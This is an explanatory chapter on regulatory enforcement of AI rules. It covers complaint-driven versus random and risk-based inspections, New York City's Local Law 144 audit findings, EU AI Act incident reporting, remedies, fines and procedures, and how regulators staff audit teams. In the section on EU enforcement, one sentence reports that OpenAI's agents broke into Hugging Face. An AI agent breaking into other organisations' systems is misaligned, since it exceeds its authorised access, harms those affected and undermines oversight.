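Even an honest audit report protects people only if a regulator reads it and makes someone fix the faults it describes. Regulators can rarely inspect every system, so they have to choose which ones to check. They can follow up complaints, inspect at random, pick the systems that seem most likely to break the rules, or wait for companies to report incidents.

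| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that people notice and trace to a system | Harm that people cannot see, or don't know how to report |
| Random inspections | How common breaches are across a whole register | Most individual breaches, and any system missing from the register |
| Risk-based selection | More breaches for each inspection | Breaches in systems that look safe |
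| Incident reports | Sudden, serious failures | Slow or statistical harm, and failures that companies don't recognise or admit |

### New York's reliance on complaints

New York City has relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, although job applicants can't easily tell when they have grounds to complain. A rejected applicant doesn't see her own score or anyone else's. To complain, she would have to find out that the employer used an automated hiring tool, work out that the law covered it, and notice that the yearly bias audit was missing.

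#### Why a missing audit may not be a breach

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for evidence that 391 employers were following the law, which had been in effect for about five months. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool (3%).

The researchers could not show that any particular employer without a published audit had broken the law. The employer might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because recruiters give other factors equal weight. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. Only the employer knows which explanation applies, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

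Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies may also explain why nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.80. An employer with a lower ratio has good reason not to publish it, since doing so could help someone sue for discrimination. The published audits therefore provide little evidence about the fairness of hiring tools in general.

The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly declaration, even if only to say that it used no covered tool. Anyone could then recognise a missing declaration as a breach, and the city could investigate suspicious ones. The city also has no central collection of audits, so investigators have to search employers' websites one by one.

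#### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

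DCWP received only two complaints in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. The auditors tested the complaint system by making 12 calls to 311, the city's general telephone line, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Staff did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools. With so few calls, the true share of misdirected calls could be anywhere from about 47% to 91%. But even at 47%, the city would lose nearly half of its telephone complaints, so the low total is weak evidence that few employers break the law.

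DCWP had also used publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union to find 32 companies that had published bias audits. It reviewed those companies and identified one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Some of the 17 may involve the same company, and a full investigation might clear others, but borderline cases are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

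DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. DCWP also did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits each year. Because it reviewed only companies that had published something, it could not have found an employer that used a tool but published nothing.

#### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

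DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, technical help from other city staff, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

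However, DCWP declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. This weakens its claim about widespread non-compliance, because DCWP lacks the evidence that could disprove the claim.

Accounts differ on whether DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found the law allows proactive enforcement but DCWP rarely used it. The Comptroller's reading is more convincing because DCWP blamed a lack of resources, not a lack of power.

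According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), DCWP now has a larger budget and staff, a new Research and Analytics Division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The commissioner can issue subpoenas. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. A good test of whether enforcement has improved would be to repeat the 12 telephone calls and have DCWP review the same 32 companies again.

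### Inspecting a sample

Random inspections don't depend on anyone noticing harm. Suppose a register lists 1,000 hiring tools and 5% of them break the rules. Each inspection has a 95% chance of landing on a compliant tool, so the chance that n inspections find at least one breach is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If 5% of the tools on the register are in breach, a random sample of 59 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one of them. So if the regulator inspects 59 tools and all comply, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the tools on the register are in breach. It would need to inspect 299 tools and find no breaches to be equally confident that the rate was below 1%.

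This assumes that inspectors recognise every breach they see. If they miss half, they need 119 inspections instead of 59. If they recognise only one in 17, as DCWP may have done, they need about 1,000. A regulator with careless inspectors would gain more from training them than from doubling the number of visits.

A regulator may also want to estimate how many tools break the rules, which takes a larger sample. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the regulator calculates

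n₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384

n = 384 / (1 + 383/1,000) = 278.

The first line assumes that half of the tools break the rules, the rate at which samples vary most. The second line reduces the sample size because the sample will cover a large part of the 1,000-entry register. If inspectors find breaches in 42 of the 278 tools, the estimated rate is 15%, and the likely range for the whole register is about 115 to 187 tools.

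A margin of five points is too wide to be much use when breaches are rare. If the true rate were 5%, the regulator could not tell whether hardly any of the tools on the register were in breach or 10% were. Narrowing the margin to two points would take 314 inspections.

#### Adding risk-based selection

Random inspections mostly examine compliant systems, so regulators also look for warning signs. The Comptroller's auditors searched two federal agencies' discrimination cases and complaints for companies that sold or used hiring tools. Other signs might be an overdue audit or a series of unexplained changes to a cut-off score.

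Suppose 200 of the 1,000 tools show warning signs, and 15% of those are in breach, compared with 2.5% of the other 800. That makes 30 breaches in the risky group and 20 in the rest. A regulator that can carry out 100 inspections a year could divide them between the two groups in several ways.

| Plan | Breaches found on average | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random from all tools | 5 | Finds few breaches |
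| 100 from the risky group | 15 | Never finds the 20 breaches elsewhere |
| 80 from the risky group, 20 from the rest | 12.5 | Takes years to learn much about the rest |

The mixed plan finds 2.5 fewer breaches a year, but it lets the regulator check whether its warning signs work. The 20 inspections outside the risky group have a 40% chance of finding at least one breach in a given year and a 92% chance over five years. If they keep finding breaches, the regulator is using the wrong signs. Without these inspections, companies could also learn which signs attract inspectors and avoid showing them.

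A regulator should not present the results of targeted inspections as typical of all tools. In this example, inspectors who visited only the risky group would find breaches in 15% of tools, three times the rate across the whole register.

### Incident reports

Companies usually learn of a serious failure before the regulator does. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

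The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule will matter in practice because engineers naturally respond to a dangerous fault by installing a new version at once. The provider can preserve the evidence and still fix the fault quickly by telling the authorities, saving a copy of the faulty version and then making the repair.

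A deployer takes over the provider's duties if it cannot reach the provider, for example because it gets no answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also tell the bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* explains.

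Incident reports will probably work better for a medical device that injures a patient than for a hiring tool that rejects too many women. No single rejection at the logistics company looks like an incident, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares the selection rates. The deadline for reporting doesn't start until the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a company that never calculates its selection rates may never have to report anything.

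*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act's approach to which incidents count as "serious" as vague and questions how companies can apply the threshold uniformly. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025, nearly two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance. The reporting duty will not apply to hiring tools before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

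A regulator can use the reports it receives to decide whom to inspect. If one employer reports that a file converter has been losing text, the regulator can ask which other employers use the same converter. It should also be suspicious when users of a system report nothing. If 40 hospitals use the same software and all the incident reports come from three of them, the other 37 may not be looking for faults.

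### Whether ignoring the law pays

An employer that weighs only money will comply if the expected penalty for a breach is higher than the cost of complying:

chance of detection × penalty > cost of complying.

Local Law 144 sets penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job posting or one applicant, so the total could be higher if the city counted every applicant separately.

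Suppose a bias audit costs $12,000, the same invented price as in the example of 300 employers. Complying is cheaper than not complying only if detection is likely enough, and how likely it must be depends on how many days of noncompliance the city counts.

| Days of violation counted | Penalty at $1,500 a day | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | Even certain detection is not enough |
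| 30 | $45,000 | 27% |
| 365 | $547,500 | 2.2% |

A chance of 2.2% looks easy to achieve, but DCWP's record suggests that it fell far short. It reviewed 32 companies in two years, or 16 a year. If the law covered 1,000 employers and DCWP recognised one violation in 17, an employer's yearly chance of detection would be

16/1,000 × 1/17 = 0.09%.

Even with the maximum penalty for a full year, the expected cost of ignoring the law would be about $515 a year, compared with $12,000 for the audit. For the two to be equal, an employer's chance of being caught each year would have to be 2.2%. DCWP would then need to make about 373 reviews a year of the same quality, or 22 that caught every violation. The number of covered employers is invented, but the real chance of being caught may have been even lower for employers that published nothing, since DCWP chose its 32 companies from those with published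 audits.

Besides paying for the audit, an employer that publishes a bad ratio may face a lawsuit, which could cost far more than the audit or the fine. A city that wanted more employers to publish could start the daily penalty on the date the audit was due instead of the date it sends a notice, which would make not publishing riskier.

The formula also assumes that employers know the odds and act on them. Many may never have heard of the law, and a letter explaining it would reach them more cheaply than a higher fine. Others will comply because they want to treat applicants fairly or fear bad publicity.

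### From finding to remedy

Once a regulator finds a breach, it has to get the fault repaired and confirm that the repair worked. The table follows an invented EU case from 2028, in which the logistics company's converter lost text from two-column CVs. Women sent CVs in this format more often than men. The authority treats the lost text as a breach of the AI Act's accuracy requirements.

| Step | What happens |
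|---|---|
| Notice | The authority sends both firms its evidence and calculations, including the impact ratio of 0.75 |
| Reply | The provider reproduces the fault; the employer explains that its recruiters never saw the extracted text |
| Corrective plan | The provider will repair the converter; until then, the employer's recruiters will read every two-column CV |
| Deadline | Ten working days, with a named manager responsible at each firm |
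| Retest | The authority replays all 5,000 applications, and 22% of both men and women now pass |
| Fine | The authority considers how long the fault lasted, and whether the provider knew about it |
| Withdrawal | If the repair had failed, the authority could have taken the tool off the market |
| Publication | The authority names the tool, the faulty versions and the repair, so that other employers can check theirs |

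Repairing the converter would not help the people it had already harmed. It damaged the CVs of 300 men and 700 women, and about 60 of the men and 140 of the women would have passed if the tool had read their work history. The corrective plan should require the employer to rescore those CVs and contact the people who now pass, at least for jobs that are still open.

The steps from notice to withdrawal broadly follow the procedure for national authorities in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 79*. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a set deadline of no more than 15 working days. That may be enough time to repair a file converter but not to retrain a model and test it properly. A company that needs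 longer could withdraw the system while it works on the fault.

If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures to restrict the system or remove it from the national market, and must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for banned practices, the measure counts as justified. The company must also apply the correction to every affected system it has sold anywhere in the EU.

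A system can follow the rules and still be dangerous. Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, a national authority that finds such a high-risk system must require the provider to remove the danger. A provider therefore cannot end an investigation just by showing that its paperwork is complete.

Regulators often neglect to retest a system after receiving a promise to fix it, because the promise makes it easy to close the file. New York City's AI governance shows why someone should check. City & State noted that about three years after the Comptroller's first audit, the city still relied on agencies to report their own tools.

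### Measures and fines for general-purpose models

The Commission itself enforces the law for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of its training data. If an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU, the Commission can ask the provider to take steps to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

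The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during these talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. This can be quicker than a contested case, but the commitments need to be specific enough to test. A promise to "strengthen monitoring" would be almost impossible to enforce unless it included something an auditor could check in the provider's records, such as reviewing every alert within 24 hours.

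Although the article speaks of requests, a provider that ignores one can face a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently in one of four ways:

- breaking the relevant rules of the Act
- failing to answer a request for documents or information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
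- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model that the Commission wants to evaluate.

For a provider with a turnover of €200 million, 3% would be only €6 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. For one with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

Summaries of the EU AI Act give different maximum fines partly because Article 99 sets separate limits for other breaches. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows the limits together.

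| Breach | Maximum fine, whichever is higher | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned AI practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 99 |
| Breaking other duties of providers and deployers | €15 million or 3% | 99 |
| Misleading a national authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | 99 |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | 101 |

Misleading the regulator could therefore cost the provider of a general-purpose model more than the maker of a hiring tool supervised by a national authority.

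Before the European Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let the provider respond. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, gives the provider at least 21 days. The Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests and the evidence suggests an infringement. These measures may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or turns out to have given misleading information, or if the systemic risks change significantly. The power to reopen is especially useful for AI, because a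 model that seemed safe may become more dangerous when its provider connects it to new tools.

Enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

### Proceedings against AI systems under the AI Office

The AI Office has similar powers over the AI systems it supervises. Under *Article 75c*, it can declare that a company has broken the rules, order it to comply within a reasonable period, and fine it within the limits of Article 99. The company must describe what it did to comply, which gives the Office specific changes to retest.

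The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. A company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, could owe up to €5 million a day. A daily penalty suits an investigation better than a single fine because the company owes more each day it withholds a document. Article 101 mentions periodic penalties in its rules for setting amounts, but gives the Commission no separate power to impose them on providers of general-purpose models.

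On 12 October 2026 the Commission published draft rules for these proceedings. It invited comments until 9 November and planned to adopt the final version before the end of the year. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, explains that companies could see the evidence file only through outside advisers. This would protect a competitor's secrets, but the company's own engineers, who may understand the evidence best, could not read the full file.

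Article 75c gives the AI Office five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten years in total. If an infringement ended in January 2027, the Office would normally have until January 2032. A qualifying step in January 2031 would move the deadline to January 2036, and further steps could move it no later than January 2037. This gives the Office time for difficult cases, but a company could wait a decade for a decision, by which time the system would probably be obsolete.

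In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute broadly supports the rules on file access and time limits, but asks for stronger protection for outsiders who give the Commission information and equal treatment of the parties on deadlines. The first request addresses a weakness in the rules already in force for general-purpose models, under which anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the Commission may give access to it during proceedings. A small firm that depends on a large provider's model may decide that sending evidence is too risky.

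#### Enforcement so far

Publicly known enforcement under the new EU powers has consisted mainly of questions, starting with the information requests of August 2026. It is too early to tell whether the AI Office will respond to poor answers with fines.

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission has also opened three channels for outside information. Members of the public can complain about systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider, and people who work with AI providers can confidentially report possible breaches. These channels could reveal problems that a company has not disclosed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post.

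National authorities will be responsible for checking most hiring and credit tools, and their preparations have been slower. Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to set up a single point of contact for market surveillance under the Act. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission that they had one.

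## Building an audit team

A regulator with wide legal powers still can't audit a hiring tool if nobody on its staff can read a change log, question an engineer or notice that 300 rows are missing from a file. Few people can do all of this well. An audit of the logistics company's tool requires seven kinds of skill, some needed for only a day or two.

### Seven roles

| Role | Task that needs it | How to get it |
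|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Chooses the claim to test, decides when the evidence is sufficient, and answers for the judgement | Permanent staff |
| Lawyer | Finds the legal basis for each request and deals with objections about trade secrets | Permanent staff |
| Data scientist or machine-learning engineer | Calculates selection rates, replays old applications, and traces why scores differ | Permanent if the regulator audits often; otherwise shared |
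| Expert in the field of use, here recruitment | Judges whether the tool rejected people who could do warehouse work | Hired for one audit |
| Social scientist | Interviews staff, watches recruiters, and tests whether they correct the tool's mistakes | Shared, or hired for one audit |
| Security specialist | Protects applicants' data and prepares any secure room for reading code | Shared |
| Evidence manager | Records what arrived and when, keeps the originals unaltered, and chases late answers | Permanent staff |

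Even a small authority should have an evidence manager, because an audit can fail on appeal if nobody can show which file the calculations came from. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a recruitment notice from July, divides this work between two kinds of post. Paralegals organise the case files and do a first review of the evidence, while operations specialists track dealings with companies and flag inconsistencies and missed deadlines. The Commission also wants lawyers with at least two years' experience in EU digital, competition or product safety law, or three years if they have no master's degree. That experience must include some hands-on work in audits, investigations or other compliance checks. The technical posts include some for social scientists who can design experiments and surveys.

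Audits of working systems have needed a similar mix of skills. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe an audit of Robot Laura, software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating. Their organisation, Eticas, tested the predictions by sex and age, which a data scientist could have done alone. It also interviewed developers and clinical staff and examined how personal data was handled, which required other skills.

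### What generalist auditors can do

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which check how their governments spend money, together wrote the original version of a guide to auditing machine-learning systems. According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* from the German office, the Bundesrechnungshof, they drew on pilot audits of AI and their experience with ordinary software projects. The guide contains a catalogue of risks and tests, and a spreadsheet that leads the auditor through them.

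Much of this work needs no specialist. Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian office's innovation lab, writes in *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* that auditing the development of an AI system has a lot in common with auditing any other project. A generalist can ask whether the agency had a clear goal and who will maintain the model after the consultants leave. It takes more knowledge to check whether developers tested the model on its training data, a mistake that makes a model look more accurate than it is. Someone with machine-learning skills should also try to reproduce the model from its documentation.

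Descriptions of the guide differ on how much its users must know. The AI Standards Hub's *Auditing machine learning algorithms* describes the guide's readers as having some knowledge of quantitative methods but no expertise in machine learning. The UK National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* says auditors should understand the principles of machine learning, common coding languages and the basics of cloud services. The two descriptions are compatible if the second applies to the whole team. The lead auditor must understand what a test result means, but only one member needs to be able to write the test.

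The British office has produced a newer catalogue with the other four and Brazil. The National Audit Office's *AI auditing tool* covers a system from governance and data through to changes and monitoring after launch, and public bodies can use it to prepare for an audit. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, has a toolkit that matches each control with signs of risk and the documents an auditor could request. Such lists help a new auditor avoid obvious gaps. Auditees can also use them to prepare the expected documents, so an auditor who collects those documents and runs no tests may learn mainly that the auditee has followed the list.

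### Staffing one audit

The plan below is for an audit of the logistics company's hiring tool and uses the nine-item information request set out earlier. The day counts are all assumptions, and they apply to a team that has done this kind of audit before and two firms that cooperate.

| Step | Who works on it, in days | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree the claim, criteria and period; check the team for conflicts of interest | Lead auditor 3, lawyer 3, data scientist 1, recruitment expert 1 | 8 |
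| 2. Write the request and prepare secure storage | Lawyer 2, evidence manager 2, lead auditor 1, data scientist 1, security specialist 1 | 7 |
| 3. Log the material and check that it is complete | Evidence manager 4, data scientist 2 | 6 |
| 4. Read the contract, manual, impact assessment and change log | Lead auditor 4, lawyer 2, recruitment expert 1 | 7 |
| 5. Calculate the selection rates, then repeat the calculation independently | Data scientist 3, second data scientist 1 | 4 |
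| 6. Compare CVs with the extracted text, replay old applications, and run matched pairs | Data scientist 8, recruitment expert 2, security specialist 1 | 11 |
| 7. Interview staff and watch recruiters at work | Social scientist 5, lead auditor 3, recruitment expert 1, evidence manager 1 | 10 |
| 8. Draft the findings and deal with both firms' replies | Lead auditor 4, lawyer 3, data scientist 2, social scientist 1 | 10 |
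| 9. Settle the judgement, finish the report and archive the evidence | Lead auditor 3, evidence manager 2, lawyer 1 | 6 |
| All steps | | 69 |

The lead auditor, lawyer and evidence manager account for 38 of the 69 days, and none of them needs to write code. The audit would take about twelve weeks because the firms have up to 15 working days to deliver the main records and need time to answer the draft. If the tests did not reveal the cause, reading the source code in a secure room might add eight days for the data scientist, four for the security specialist and two for the lawyer, bringing the total to 83.

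A regulator that ran 12 such audits a year would need its main data scientist for 204 days, which is nearly a full-time job, but a security specialist for only 24, so the security specialist's post may be the better one to share.

The second data scientist should start from the original file and not see the first one's code, since two people running the same faulty program will get the same wrong answer. Each specialist signs their own part. The lead auditor signs the judgement, for example that the tool's impact ratio of 0.75 does not meet the criterion of 0.80. If a team member disagrees, the report should record the disagreement and the reasons. The lead auditor should be a permanent employee, because a contractor may be working elsewhere when the company appeals. A senior official who took no part in the audit then decides on any order or fine.

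### Why specialists are hard to recruit

The EU's AI Office has had trouble hiring technical staff for audit teams. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its recent job advertisements offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with little tax to pay. Most European employers would consider that a good salary, but technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven-figure packages.

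Besides the problem of pay, hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The Commission employs only EU citizens, and it was under political pressure to balance the nationalities of its staff. Many of the Europeans with the right skills had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

The EU AI Office's search for a lead scientific adviser shows how long a senior post can stay empty. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in 2024 against giving the job to a Commission official, since an adviser without scientific standing would struggle to attract other scientists. Applications closed that December. About 20 months later, the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that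 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist. He came from outside the Commission, as Petropoulos and Reddel had wanted, but took up the post only around the time enforcement began.

Staff numbers have grown since 2025, though apparently more slowly than planned. Before the enforcement powers began in August 2026, Commissioner Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*. Other counts of that unit are slightly lower. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 in late July, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a September New York Times article that gave about 40. The safety unit and the unit for regulation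 and compliance had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

The July 2026 recruitment notice offers about 40 more posts during 2027, if the budget allows, but keeps several old obstacles. Candidates must still be EU citizens, register in a separate database as well as apply, and possibly sit a multiple-choice test before an interview. Successful candidates get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Under the draft rules for AI systems, a case could remain open for up to ten years after the infringement ended, so the people who gathered the evidence could all have left before the Commission imposed a fine.

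#### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recruited much faster. By August 2025, less than two years after its launch, it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Transformer attributes this partly to pay above normal civil service rates and freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It also started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

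The funding gap may widen. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The institute, however, has no AI law to enforce, so it can hire talented researchers who have never worked on an enforcement case. The AI Office also needs people who can defend a finding in court. Its managers could still copy the institute's fast hiring and flexible pay, although opening posts to other nationalities would mean changing rules that apply to the whole Commission.

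### Ways to fill the gaps

| Method | Conflict of interest or loss of knowledge | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Recruits from industry may go easy on a former employer, or return to it knowing how the regulator works | Keep them off cases about recent employers, and set a waiting period before they join a company they audited |
| Secondments (temporary loans of staff) | The secondee expects to go back, and takes the experience along | Accept nobody from a company the regulator supervises, and pair each secondee with a permanent employee |
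| Expert panels | Members may hold shares in the industry or receive research money from it | Publish their interests and exclude them from cases that touch those interests |
| Contractors | A firm may hope to win the auditee as a client, and may keep the code it wrote | Ban work for the auditee for a fixed period, and make the regulator the owner of all code and notes |
| A unit shared between regulators | Each regulator may lose the ability to frame its own questions, and urgent cases may crowd out the rest | Reserve days for each regulator, which keeps its own lead auditor and someone who can read technical results |

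Higher pay makes most sense for permanent data scientists, who are needed in nearly every audit. An authority that checks hiring tools doesn't have to match the salaries of the leading AI companies, because comparing selection rates and replaying CVs are ordinary data science. Far more people can do that than can investigate how an advanced model behaves during training. For advanced models, the regulator will probably have to hire from the companies it supervises. Both the AI Office and the British institute have recruited from Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, so the rules about former employers will matter.

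Contractors are useful when a regulator needs a recruitment expert for five days, but the regulator should ask to see an audit they have completed. In a 2022 survey cited by Galdon Clavell and Magaard, only 37% of people who described themselves as practitioners in algorithmic auditing had taken part in an audit. The market may have matured since then, but a regulator still can't judge experience from a job title.

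Panels suit narrow scientific questions better than daily casework. The EU's scientific panel has 60 independent experts and supports national authorities as well as the AI Office, which gives a small country access to experts it could never employ. The panel can't replace an audit team, because the authority still needs someone who can ask it a precise question and recognise a poor answer. Another pool of experts works for Europe's data protection authorities. It produced the EDPB's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), a machine-learning audit method that any of those authorities can reuse after the expert's contract ends.

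British regulators share knowledge about AI audits, but not staff, through a skill-share group run by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The forum brings together the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services. The DRCF (2026) says the group was "refreshed" on 20 April 2026. In November 2025 its members compared their legal powers to investigate AI. In March 2026 they discussed how to use formal requests to get better answers from companies, and later sessions were to cover tests on live systems and with artificial data. Regulators outside the forum can ask to join.

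Meetings like these cost little and create few conflicts of interest, but they cannot supply 17 days of a data scientist's time. The DRCF says the group is already speeding up learning but gives no measure of this. One test would be whether members' information requests now need fewer rounds of correction. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants legislation to give regulators the resources to hire data scientists and other technical experts. It also advises regulators to share expertise with academics and civil-society organisations.

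It seems best for most authorities to employ a permanent lead auditor, lawyer and evidence manager, along with at least one technical employee, and to use a shared unit for security and social science. If contractors do all the technical work, the authority will have to buy the same knowledge again for every audit.

### Regulators with few specialists

In much of the world, a regulator may not have even one of these specialists. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over ten years. Their count leaves out unpublished work, including two of Eticas's own audits. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone.

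Published cases show that a small team can find problems using limited material. Eticas audited Robot Laura using 2,874 records from one hospital and Aequitas, an existing toolkit for measuring differences between groups. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, the software's warning was right for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women. The software also missed younger women at risk more often than other patients. In Argentina, a university laboratory used the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy to reconstruct it, and found contaminated training data.

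Reusable methods reduce the work further. Eticas worked with the German development agency GIZ and local experts on 13 lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, then published the method as a guide. A team that uses the guide doesn't have to invent its own questions and templates. Local experts are harder to replace, because a visiting auditor may not notice that a chatbot misunderstands a regional dialect or that a register leaves out migrant families.

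Some mistakes still take statistical training to spot. Eticas audited a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of being separated from their families, which happened to about 3 in 1,000 children. The system's developers reported an AUROC of 0.94. It triggered alerts for the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the children who were separated. If these rates held for all 3.9 million children, the system would flag 195,000, of whom roughly 8,500, or one in 23, would be separated from their families. An auditor with only a checklist might well have accepted the 0.94, but a statistician borrowed from a university for a few days could have done this calculation.

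Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits are scarce because funding is scarce, and that "capacity follows funded demand". They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their money. Eticas would stand to gain from such a rule, but its record supports part of the argument, since each of the engagements took place because a funder chose to pay. Money alone won't be enough, though, because the same paper describes institutions without the staff to act on a system's warnings, and they would struggle to act on an audit too. The grant should therefore also pay for someone at the regulator to work alongside the auditors and follow up the findings.

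Before work begins, the contract should settle whether the report will be published and what the auditors can access. Eticas delivered its report on the child-risk system in March 2020, but the bodies that commissioned it never published it. In India, Amnesty International could not complete an audit of a welfare system because it was refused access, an obstacle that even a large team would have met.

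### AI tools in audit work

Brand and Hoffmann (2025) observe in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* that auditors increasingly use AI in their own work. AI helps most clearly by reading more material than a team has time for. But the outside investigators at OpenAI found that the AI they used for reading was often unreliable, and Pan and colleagues hand-checked only ten of the Australian transparency statements that GPT-5 graded. Even if a person had agreed with the model on all ten, its true error rate could have been as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

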